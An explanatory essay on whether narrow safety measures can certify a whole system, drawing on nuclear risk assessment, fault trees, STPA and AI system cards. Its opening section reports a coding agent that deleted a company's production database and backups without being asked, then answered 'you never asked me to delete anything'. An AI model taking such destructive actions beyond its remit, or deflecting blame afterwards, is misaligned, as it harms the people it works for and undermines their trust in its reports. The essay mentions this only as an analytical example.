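# When narrow safety measures can certify a whole system

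## What it means to certify a system from narrow measures

To *certify* a system is to give adequate grounds for the claim that its risk, in a stated use, is below a stated limit. Governments have long required safety certification for aircraft and nuclear plants, and driverless cars and AI products now face similar demands. Until a system has a long record in service, nobody can observe its safety directly. Engineers, regulators and developers therefore measure smaller things, such as how often a valve sticks or how often a chatbot helps with a fraud, and reason from those results to the whole system. A *narrow measure* covers one component, function or kind of harm, and a *bundle* is a set of narrow measures offered together as evidence about a whole system. Engineers have long disputed whether a bundle can ever provide adequate grounds for certification, and the same dispute has arisen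 more recently in AI.

Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 is a long document of test results. It includes separate tests for compliance with harmful requests, for bias, and for resistance to prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read. Suppose a small software company sees good results on all three and concludes that a coding assistant running on the model is safe to use on the company's systems. Even if each result is accurate, that conclusion is a much larger claim than the three results combined.

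On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. The account comes from the firm's founder, Jer Crane. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that Railway's design let the same call wipe the backups, and that a 30-hour outage followed. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had wanted to "fix" a mismatch in credentials and that "you never asked me to delete anything", as quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

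A language model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of what caused it. Nothing suggests that Crane relied on those three tests in particular, and Anthropic's card contains many others. But his account doesn't involve bias, a request for harm or a planted instruction, so a model with perfect scores on all three tests could have caused the same loss.

### Hazards, safety and reliability

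A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. In a nuclear plant example from Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind, which the plant's engineers cannot control, and on the distance to the nearest city, over which they may have no say. The handbook warns against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is a possible cause. The hazard is a vehicle too close to an obstacle, which can happen even when the brakes work. By the same reasoning, the hazard at PocketOS was a state in which one command could destroy the live data and the backups together. The agent's guess about credentials triggered the loss, but a tired employee might have triggered it on another day.

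*Safety* here means an acceptably low risk of harm from a system in a stated use and setting. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and *Safety*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, also refer to reducing risk to acceptable levels. In the chapter's example, people may accept a delivery robot on the pavement if its accidents are rare, and much rarer than those of human operators. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson defines safety more strictly, as the absence of accidents. That is a good target for a designer, but it is hard to use in certification, because evidence can sometimes show that a risk is below a limit, but no finite amount of it can show that a system will never cause an accident.

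The words "use and setting" matter too. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson imagines someone firing a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun's reliability and the action are the same in both places, but the level of safety is completely different.

*Reliability* is the probability that a part or system does what its specification says for a stated time. It differs from safety, though people often treat it as a stand-in. Leveson's example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that consistently makes its product while steadily releasing toxins. A factory press that stops whenever the sensor on its guard loses signal is safe but unreliable, because it may halt ten times in a shift but doesn't injure its operators.

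Sometimes an engineer has to choose between reliability and safety. Thicker walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse. The *Safety* chapter takes this example from Leveson and adds that a valve that releases gas early can make a tank with thinner, less reliable walls the safer one.

Much of the data in bundles is reliability data under another name. The same chapter includes a machine-learned model's accuracy and its robustness (whether its output stays the same when an input changes slightly). Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. That is logically correct, but reliability figures can still be useful. When harm can arise only from parts breaking down, they provide most of the information needed, and Leveson acknowledges in the column that adding them up can come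 close to a real safety assessment for simple systems made only of hardware.

### Parts, functions and harms

The failure rate of a valve measures a component. Engineers can carry the figure over when they use the same valve in another plant, which makes it easy to reuse but also easy to misapply. The speed at which a system recovers from a fault measures a function. Engineers use such measures for water networks, and a good result requires many parts to work together, though only at one job. The share of fraud requests with which a chatbot complies measures a kind of harm. It reflects everything inside the chatbot that bears on fraud, but does not measure the safety of its medical advice.

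These quantities have different units (failures per hour, minutes, percentages), so they can't simply be added. Even measures in the same unit may not be comparable. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 through 98 test cases of extended conversation in ten risk areas, including deadly weapons and influence operations, and reported the percentage of appropriate responses for each area. In the system card, Anthropic warns readers not to compare scores across areas, because each test case has its own grading rubric and the difficulty may vary. Scores of 95 per cent on weapons and 90 per cent on influence operations, for example, would not mean that the model is safer on weapons.

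### Where the system ends

Before assessing whether a system is safe, someone has to set the *system boundary*, which determines which people, machines and surroundings count as part of the system. The *STPA Handbook* leaves this choice to the analyst and recommends including whatever the designers have some control over. At PocketOS, a boundary around the model alone misses the hazard because it excludes the cloud provider and the backups. The hazard becomes visible when the boundary includes the agent, the interface it could call and the place where the backups were stored.

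Changing what counts as part of the system can change a score even when the model stays the same. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better on its own website, where safety instructions precede each conversation, than through the API without those instructions. The website's score therefore doesn't apply to a product built on the bare API, which is a different system.

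McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call traditional safety engineering "downstream" because it assesses a system in a specific setting, such as a driverless car on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. They describe work on frontier AI models as mostly "upstream", meaning that it looks at what a model can or will do apart from any one application.

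Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that upstream work can establish very little about misuse. Their best example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email is an ordinary email about an urgent deadline, and the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could refuse to write all such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. They limit the argument mainly to misuse and exempt some outputs, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, argues that it sometimes makes sense to put safety measures into the model itself. That seems correct, but it is a claim about where to intervene. Training a model to refuse certain requests may lower the risk of every product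 that uses it and still leave the remaining risk of any one product unknown.

### Finding faults, comparing systems, certifying one

People use bundles of narrow measures for different purposes, which require very different evidence. In November 2025 a consumer group, the US PIRG Education Fund, published tests of AI toys that talk to children, including Kumma, a teddy bear running on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) reports that Kumma told children how to light matches and discussed adult topics, and that its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales. The tests were enough to find faults, because one bad answer proves that a fault exists, however patchy the rest of the testing. But Leveson's column repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence,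 so a clean result would not have been proof that the toy had no faults.

The group also compared the bear with two other toys. The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025) reported that a plush rocket called Grok and a wheeled robot called Miko 3 had stronger guardrails. A comparison like this can tolerate a fair amount of error in the test. If the questions are too easy, but equally so for every toy, the ranking may still be right. It can help a parent choose among the three, but it doesn't show whether any of them should be in a child's bedroom.

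AI developers also mostly compare one model with another. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor in any of the ten risk areas, which is reassuring only if the predecessor was safe enough. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the results mixed. The model rarely refused harmless requests, but it answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Judging which model is safer overall requires deciding how much each result counts.

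Certification needs an absolute figure, or at least an upper bound, and a limit to compare it with. Certification is the only use of narrow measures in dispute from here on. A bundle of measures that cannot certify a system may still be excellent for finding faults or for choosing between two products.

### From score to verdict

Certifying a system from a bundle of narrow measures takes four inferences: from a score to the property it measures, from that property to the system's behaviour in use, from that behaviour to the frequency of hazards, and from that frequency to the verdict. Each inference requires a premise that the score does not supply.

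Suppose a chatbot refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with fraud. This result describes how it responded to those 100 requests. It also describes the chatbot's resistance to fraud only if the measure is *valid*, meaning that it tracks this property and not, for instance, a tendency to refuse requests containing the word "scam". Audits of AI benchmarks examine validity, among other things.

Next, the result has to *hold in use*. In Anthropic's tests of extended conversation, another Claude model played the user, following a script of tactics and personas written by the company's policy experts. Real scammers may be more patient, or may try something the experts never thought of. The product may also give the model tools it didn't have in the test.

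A model that never fails in testing can still fail many times in use. Anthropic ran each of its 98 cases ten times, for nearly 1,000 conversations. Suppose a model failed none of 1,000. If the conversations were independent and typical of real use, the tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 (the usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials). A product that handled 100,000 such conversations a month could still fail about 300 times a month. But ten runs of one case are not really independent. If they tend to go the same way, the evidence is closer to 98 trials than to 1,000, and the bound rises to about 3 in 100.

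That covers one kind of harm. The risk of the whole system is a sum over all its hazards:

R = f₁p₁s₁ + f₂p₂s₂ + … + fₙpₙsₙ

Here f is how often the system enters a given hazard, p is the chance that the hazard then leads to harm in the stated setting, and s is how severe the harm is. Certifying the system means giving adequate grounds for believing that R is below the limit. Rough labels such as "unlikely" and "severe" are usually enough for deciding which hazards to deal with first, as the *Safety* chapter notes, but they are not enough to show that the total R is below the limit.

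The sum also requires complete *coverage*, at least of the hazards that matter, because a hazard that nobody listed counts as zero. Testing fraud with another thousand prompts makes the fraud estimate more precise but does not add a hazard missing from the list.

The analyst must also know how failures depend on each other. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a hundred, and their misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If the same trick defeats both, one in a hundred does. The safeguards' separate scores are the same in both cases.

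The analyst must also know the interactions, meaning how parts that each behave tolerably can produce a hazard together. PocketOS had three weaknesses, any one of which a firm might tolerate for years: an agent that sometimes guessed, a cloud service that acted on a single call, and backups that the same call could reach.

Last, the verdict needs a limit on risk. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, for whom and in return for what, because measurements can't determine this.

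Four positions on bundles differ over which of these premises anyone can establish. The first is that analysts can calculate a system's safety from measures of its parts if they also model how the failures combine. Leveson and others in system safety reply that safety is a property only of the whole system, so an assessment has to start with the system's hazards and work down to the parts. Others would accept narrow measures only as part of a safety case, an explicit argument that sets out every step from evidence to claim so that critics can challenge it. The most cautious position is that each narrow measure supports only its own narrow claim, so the valve's failure rate is evidence only about the valve.

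## The case for calculating system safety from its parts

In 1975 about 50 large nuclear reactors were supplying electricity in the United States. Reactors of their type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a single melted core. That record fits a meltdown every 1,000 reactor-years, and it also fits one every million. The risks therefore "had to be estimated, rather than measured", as Norman Rasmussen of MIT and his team wrote in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

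A nuclear plant's pumps and valves are numerous and fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured. An analyst who knows these rates, and how part failures combine, can calculate how often meltdowns will occur even if none has happened yet. The calculation also shows which part to improve first and gives critics a figure to challenge. A regulator who approves a plant on judgement alone also accepts some risk, but doesn't state how much.

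### Structure functions and cut sets

Reliability theorists describe how parts combine with a *structure function*. They give each part a value x, which is 1 if the part works and 0 if it has failed. The structure function φ takes the values of all the parts and returns 1 if the system works and 0 if it has failed. For a system that needs all three of its parts, which engineers call a series system,

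φ = x₁x₂x₃

because a single zero makes the product zero. Two parts that back each other up form a parallel system, for which

φ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

This is zero only when both parts have failed.

*Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, a University of Oslo textbook by Huseby and Dahl, defines a *monotone* system as one in which repairing a part never makes the system worse. A *coherent* system is a monotone system in which every part matters, meaning that for some state of the other parts, its failure makes the system fail. Coherence has been a standard concept since the work of the mathematicians Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan. Most machinery is coherent, but there are exceptions. If a pipe is leaking fuel, for example, repairing the broken pump that feeds it could cause a fire.

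Engineers can use the function to settle some design questions before collecting data. Huseby and Dahl prove that in a monotone system, a spare for each part is always at least as good as a spare copy of the whole system. Suppose the system is a pump and a valve. If there are two complete copies, and the pump breaks in one and the valve breaks in the other, both copies stop. With separate spares, the working pump can still feed the working valve.

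In a monotone system, the analyst can also replace the function with a list of *minimal cut sets*. A cut set is a group of parts that brings the system down if they all fail, and it is minimal if repairing any one of them would restore the system. A series system of three parts has three minimal cut sets of one part each, and a pair of backups has one minimal cut set of two parts. The three weaknesses at PocketOS form a cut set, because the firm would probably have kept its data if any one of them had been absent.

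The list of cut sets is usually much shorter than a list of every combination of working and failed parts. A system of 20 parts has more than a million such combinations, and each further part doubles the number. Finding the cut sets of a large system also takes a lot of computing, but the shortest ones are useful even without failure rates, because a cut set with one member is a part with no backup.

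To calculate a system's probability of failure from its structure, an analyst needs the parts' failure rates and a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is Lusser's law, named after the engineer Robert Lusser. If the parts of a series system fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Two parts with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, which is lower than either. A hundred parts with reliabilities of 0.99 make a system with a reliability of about 0.37.

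### Two systems built from the same parts

Lusser's law requires independence, which part tests can't establish. How much this matters depends on the structure.

Suppose a system has three parts, each with a 0.01 chance of failing on a given mission, and the system fails if any one of them does. If the failures are independent, the chance of system failure is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.0297. If the parts always fail together, the chance is 0.01, the same as for a single part. If no two parts ever fail on the same mission, the chances add up to 0.03. Every other form of dependence gives a result between 0.01 and 0.03.

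A system with two of these parts, each with a 0.01 chance of failing, might fail only when both parts do. If the failures are independent, the system's chance of failing is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. That chance is 0.01 if the parts always fail together and zero if they never do.

For the three-part system, the part measurements bound the system's risk without any knowledge of dependence. Someone who wrongly assumes independence will understate the risk by at most 0.0003. For the redundant pair, the same measurements show only that two parts are no worse than one. The spare makes the system a hundred times safer only if we assume that the parts fail independently. From part data alone, a certifier can pass the three-part system against a limit of 0.05, but can neither pass nor fail the pair against a limit of 0.001.

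In a series system, the chance that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the parts' separate chances of failing. But with a hundred parts at 0.01 each, that sum is 1, which rules nothing out. For the sum over a hundred critical parts to stay below 1 in 1,000, each part would have to fail less than once in 100,000 missions. In general, as Huseby and Dahl note, the reliability of a system with dependent parts depends on the full joint distribution of their states, and the parts' separate reliabilities give only upper and lower bounds.

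A calculated risk can be very small if safeguards are assumed to fail independently. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts a dispute in the late 1960s over how likely reactors were to fail to shut down when something went wrong. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Multiplying the failure rates of five independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would give a figure roughly that small. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the government's Atomic Energy Commission, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense". E. P. Epler, a consultant who also considered shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, thought that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

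### A small fault tree and event tree

Nuclear analysts combine two kinds of diagram. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the part failures that could cause it. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. An *event tree* starts from an initial failure and branches forward according to whether each safety system works.

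Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years on average (the figures here are illustrative). The loss of water stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which will melt unless an emergency system supplies more water. This system has two pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone, and both draw through the same valve.

At the top of the fault tree is "no emergency water". Below it is an OR gate, because either of two things is sufficient: the valve stays shut, or the pumps fail. Below the pump branch is an AND gate, because both pumps have to fail. The minimal cut sets are therefore the valve alone and the two pumps together. If the valve fails once in 1,000 demands and each pump once in 100, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing emergency water is 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0011. (The sum ignores the tiny chance that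 both cut sets fail at once.)

The event tree then carries this figure forward. Suppose that after a melt the containment building fails early one time in ten.

| After the pipe breaks | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | Core stays intact | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, building holds at first | Core melts, slower release | about 1 in 1 million |
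| Cooling fails, building fails early | Core melts, large early release | about 1 in 9 million |

The bottom row gives the frequency f for one term in the sum R. The chance and severity of harm still depend on the wind and on who lives nearby.

Even this small calculation helps in deciding which backup to add. The valve accounts for ten-elevenths of the cooling failures, so a third pump would reduce the risk of a meltdown by only about 9 per cent, while a backup valve would cut it by a factor of about eleven. But if the two pumps always fail together, the chance of losing emergency water rises to 0.011 and meltdowns become ten times as frequent.

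Each probability in an event tree must also be conditional on the events before it. The 0.0011 must be the chance that the cooling fails *when a pipe has just broken*. If the break floods the pump room, a failure rate from routine tests will be too low.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Before 1975, attempts to calculate the risk of a reactor accident gave wildly different answers. Wellock describes two from the mid-1960s. One firm, working from limited operating data, could say only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. A second estimate, based on judgement, failure data and system diagrams, ranged from once in 100 million years to once in 10 quadrillion years. Regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

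Rasmussen's study, WASH-1400, was the first full-scale use of what engineers now call *probabilistic risk assessment*, the calculation of the probabilities and consequences of accidents. It took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. The team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system in those paths would fail. They based the lowest level of the fault trees on data about pumps, pipes and valves, and about mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. The NRC also published an appendix on ways of bounding "common mode" failures, in which one cause disables several parts. The team then matched the possible releases with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations.

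The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Most melts would kill nobody in the short term, and an accident with ten or more early deaths would happen about once in 3 million years at any one plant. They estimated that these probabilities could be off by about a factor of five in either direction.

Critics attacked the study's unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data and flawed calculations, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its support. Yet the reviewers thought that the NRC should use fault and event trees more widely, and on their recommendation it published the *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981. According to Wellock, the study recovered its reputation because it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. This is good evidence that the trees can find weak points, but weaker evidence that they give the right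 overall accident frequency, since analysts can rank the weak points correctly and still get the frequency wrong.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation is reliable only if its structure includes every path that matters. Rasmussen's team admitted they could not prove they had considered every accident sequence. But they had good reason to think the list was nearly complete, because a large release requires melted fuel and they knew where all the significant radioactive material was. Few other technologies have a single physical event that every major accident must involve.

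Even with a complete list of parts, an analyst can get the system's structure wrong. Huseby and Dahl describe a machine in which a capacitor protects an electrical unit from high voltage. The machine runs without the capacitor, so the capacitor is irrelevant in a diagram of the machine's structure, but removing it may shorten the unit's life. They solve this by treating the capacitor and the unit as one part, which works well as long as someone has noticed the connection.

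In any monotone system that can both work and fail, the system works whenever all its parts do. An accident in which nothing breaks therefore has a calculated probability of zero unless the analyst has added its cause to the tree as a separate event. This is the main point on which Leveson and other system-safety engineers disagree with the method.

In the simplest theory, each part either works or doesn't, which suits a valve that should open. More elaborate versions allow for partial failure, but with any version somebody also has to define failure. If "working" means making the product, Leveson's chemical plant counts as working even while it releases toxins.

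The failure data must come from similar parts in similar use, and the setting must stay the same. Rasmussen's team, for example, were willing to multiply the risk of one reactor by 100 to cover the plants expected by about 1980, but not by 1,000 for the year 2000, because the reactors of 2000 would be different machines.

### One input or a pass mark

The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with qualitative engineering judgement, which it calls "risk-informed" regulation. A low calculated probability can therefore support the case for a plant, but does not decide it alone. This is sensible when the uncertainty in the total probability may be larger than the gap between that total and the limit.

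Other regulators set numerical limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that this equals one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 aircraft-years. No manufacturer can fly a new design for that long before selling it, so anyone who wants a limit this strict has to accept calculation as evidence.

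A numerical safety limit can be stricter for large accidents than for small ones. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer drew a limit as a curve, with the size of a radioactive release on one axis and its permitted probability on the other. He thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve to require large releases to be disproportionately rare.

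NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recalls that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from doing more such work, and the agency relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A numerical safety target can tempt engineers to assume a little more independence between component failures, since that is often enough to meet the target.

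### Risk assessment for AI

Governments have begun to ask AI developers for something similar. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but doesn't define it. Recent proposals adapt the nuclear method. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so researchers divide the path from the model to the harm instead.

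Murray and colleagues at SaferAI do this for cyberattacks. They classify attackers, targets and types of attack, which gives 560 combinations in their example, and choose a few representative scenarios. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. They first make these estimates without AI, then ask experts how a model that could solve a particular benchmark task, but nothing harder, would change each one. A computer simulation draws repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a range for annual damage.

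As a check, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that one cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved one reviewer and tested whether an expert notices planted errors. It would not catch an error that most experts share.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, and trace how each might lead to harm. According to Murray and colleagues, they suggest estimating the likelihood of harm by multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. Because each probability is conditional on the earlier events, the product is correct whether or not the events are independent.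 The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because there is little data.

Dependence is a serious problem for AI because an attack succeeds only if all its steps do. An attack therefore has the same structure as the redundant pair, with each step a barrier the attacker must get past. Suppose an attack has three steps and a model gives a novice a one-in-ten chance at each. If the steps are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If the same skill decides all three, one attempt in ten may succeed.

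*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) says such links are likely. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Yet most current risk models assume independence, which the paper calls "rarely justified". Modelling the links is laborious, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45. Murray is a co-author, so the criticism comes from people who want the method to succeed.

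Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, raises two further problems. AI risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so many of their results may be lower bounds. And the catastrophes haven't occurred, so nobody can compare the predictions with outcomes. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions. Even if the models give different totals, they may show that the same safeguard would help most, much as the small fault tree showed that a second valve would. That is useful to a developer with a limited budget. But certification needs an upper bound on risk, which lower bounds can't provide even when they agree.

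### Do software and AI models have failure rates?

A common objection is that a failure rate makes sense for a pump, which wears out, but not for software, because a program with a bug fails every time it receives the same input. AI models seem even less suited to failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI model to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, and they accept that standard calculations of the time between failures are not enough.

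Ordinary software can still have a failure rate, which depends on both the program and its inputs. A program that crashes every 29 February is entirely predictable, but it still fails on about one day in 1,461. The rate holds as long as neither the program nor the pattern of use changes. Rasmussen's team also included operators' mistakes in their trees, even though people, like software, don't fail the way pumps do.

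But AI products change often. In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose treating each new version as a repair that should leave the system better than new, and tracking the failure rate and the average time between failures. They acknowledge that a model's performance can also decline when the world changes, for example when slang changes on the platform whose posts it classifies, so failures have to be counted after release too. They demonstrate the approach with status data from AI services such as OpenAI's, which can be used to measure outages. This shows that an AI service's reliability failures can be measured, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure the failures that matter for safety, such as dangerous advice.

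Wisakanto and colleagues give up precision instead. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude, and require assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. The failure rate can then vary, as long as it stays inside its band. But uncertainty multiplies along a path. If analysts know the probability of each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, they may know the product only to within a factor of 1,000. A risk known only to be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million a year is low enough to certify against a limit of 1 in 1,000, but not against a limit of 1 in a million.

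## The case that safety belongs to the whole system

Washington State's car ferries once came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. A local rental firm had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car parked on a moving ferry does. The ferries, cars and device all worked as intended, so a fault tree of engine and ramp failures would have missed the problem.

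Nancy Leveson tells this story in the *STPA Handbook*, alongside several aircraft accidents. She argues that an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification, so data on the parts alone can't show that a system is safe. She calls safety an *emergent* property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and that no part has it alone.

Leveson accepts that engineers can work out some properties of a machine from its parts, as when they find its weight by weighing the pieces. The method works for other properties too, if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine two at a time. She thinks older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions. Software made it easy to connect far more things than anyone can keep in mind.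 Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her claim that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from programs that correctly followed flawed requirements, not from coding errors.

### Safety as a control problem

Every method of hazard analysis assumes something about how accidents happen. Fault trees assume that one failure leads to another. Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), assumes that accidents happen when a system's controls do not keep its behaviour within safe limits, which she calls constraints. One constraint is that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart.

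A *controller* can be a person, a program or an organisation. It issues commands, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a *process model*, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. A pilot's process model is a set of beliefs, while a program's is the values of some variables. Controllers are arranged in levels. In aviation, air traffic control directs the flight crew, the crew directs the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. Managers and regulators are above them all.

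*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, the power to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and an accurate enough model of how it behaves. A broken sensor removes the controller's way to observe the system, so STAMP still covers ordinary failures. It also covers a sensor that works perfectly but measures the wrong thing.

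### A hazard analysis of a train door

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis built on STAMP. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) demonstrates it on a train's automatic doors.

The analyst starts with the *losses* to prevent, which here are a passenger falling out of the train, being injured by a closing door, or being unable to escape in an emergency. The analyst then lists the *hazards*: the doors close on someone in the doorway, they open when the train is moving or away from a platform, or people can't get out during an emergency. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the doors must stay closed while the train is moving".

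The analyst then draws the *control structure*. In this example, a door controller sends commands to open and close the doors, and needs feedback about the doors, the doorway and the train's movement. The drawing shows who or what can give each command and what information the command is based on. It doesn't show wiring, so engineers can draw it before choosing any parts.

The third step in STPA is to find the *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands that would create a hazard in some situation. They fall into four types.

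| What goes wrong | Command to open | Command to close |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Doors stay shut during an evacuation | Train leaves with its doors open |
| It comes in the wrong situation | Doors open between stations | Doors close on a passenger |
| It comes at the wrong time | Doors open before the train stops | Doors close while people are still boarding |
| It ends too soon | Doors do not open fully in an emergency | Doors do not close fully |

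The *STPA Handbook* calls these four types provably complete, but only as a list of the ways one command can go wrong. The analyst still has to supply the commands and hazards, and could leave some out. In Thomas's analysis, doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop are not hazardous, because he did not count inconvenience as a loss.

Finally, the analyst looks for *causal scenarios* that explain each unsafe action. Suppose the controller closes the doors on a passenger because its process model wrongly shows the doorway as clear. The sensor may have failed, the signal may have arrived late, or the designers may never have included a sensor. A fault tree would probably include the failed sensor but could easily omit the missing one, because a part that doesn't exist has no failure rate. The analyst also has to consider safe commands that the doors don't carry out, perhaps because a motor jams.

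Even this small table shows a conflict. If a train fills with smoke and stops in a tunnel, opening the doors and keeping them shut create different hazards. The designers have to decide which hazard matters more, and they can't do that using reliability data on the doors, however much they have.

But STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. The handbook describes it as a worst-case method and tells analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists. That is sensible for a designer who wants to remove hazards, but it leaves most of the risk sum R unknown to a certifier, because the analysis lists the hazards but gives neither their frequency nor the chance that they lead to harm.

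### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In 1984, after studying the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two features. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't see. The second is tight coupling, which means that the system has so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one part, such as a cancelled lecture, rarely disrupts the others. A nuclear plant has both features. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they are built into the system rather than that they are frequent.

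He also thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding parts that might interact. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, side with Leveson on this point. She argues that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model, instead of simply adding it to the existing design. Better still, they can redesign the system to remove the hazard, which reduces both risk and complexity.

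If Perrow is right, his argument counts against STPA as well as fault trees, because both require someone to foresee the interactions. But it doesn't rule out certification, because an accident that is bound to happen eventually might happen once in a century or once in a million years, and we can't tell which from a system's complexity and coupling. Perrow gives good grounds for distrusting a tiny calculated risk for a complex, tightly coupled system, but he doesn't show that the true risk is high.

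### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 during its descent. The spacecraft was meant to slow down using the atmosphere, a parachute and finally its engines, which the software had to shut off when sensors in the legs signalled contact with the ground. According to the *STPA Handbook*, engineers knew that the legs would also produce false signals as they unfolded, but nobody put this in the software requirements. One possible reason is that the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor.

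The software probably registered the jolt of the legs as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* put the impact speed at about 50 miles per hour. In his STPA tutorial, Thomas writes that every component performed exactly as designed.

The cause of the lander's loss is uncertain. As planned, the lander stopped transmitting before it entered the atmosphere, so engineers had no data from the descent, Spaceflight Now reported at the time. The review board also considered other causes plausible, including a loss of control and a landing surface that the craft couldn't handle, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

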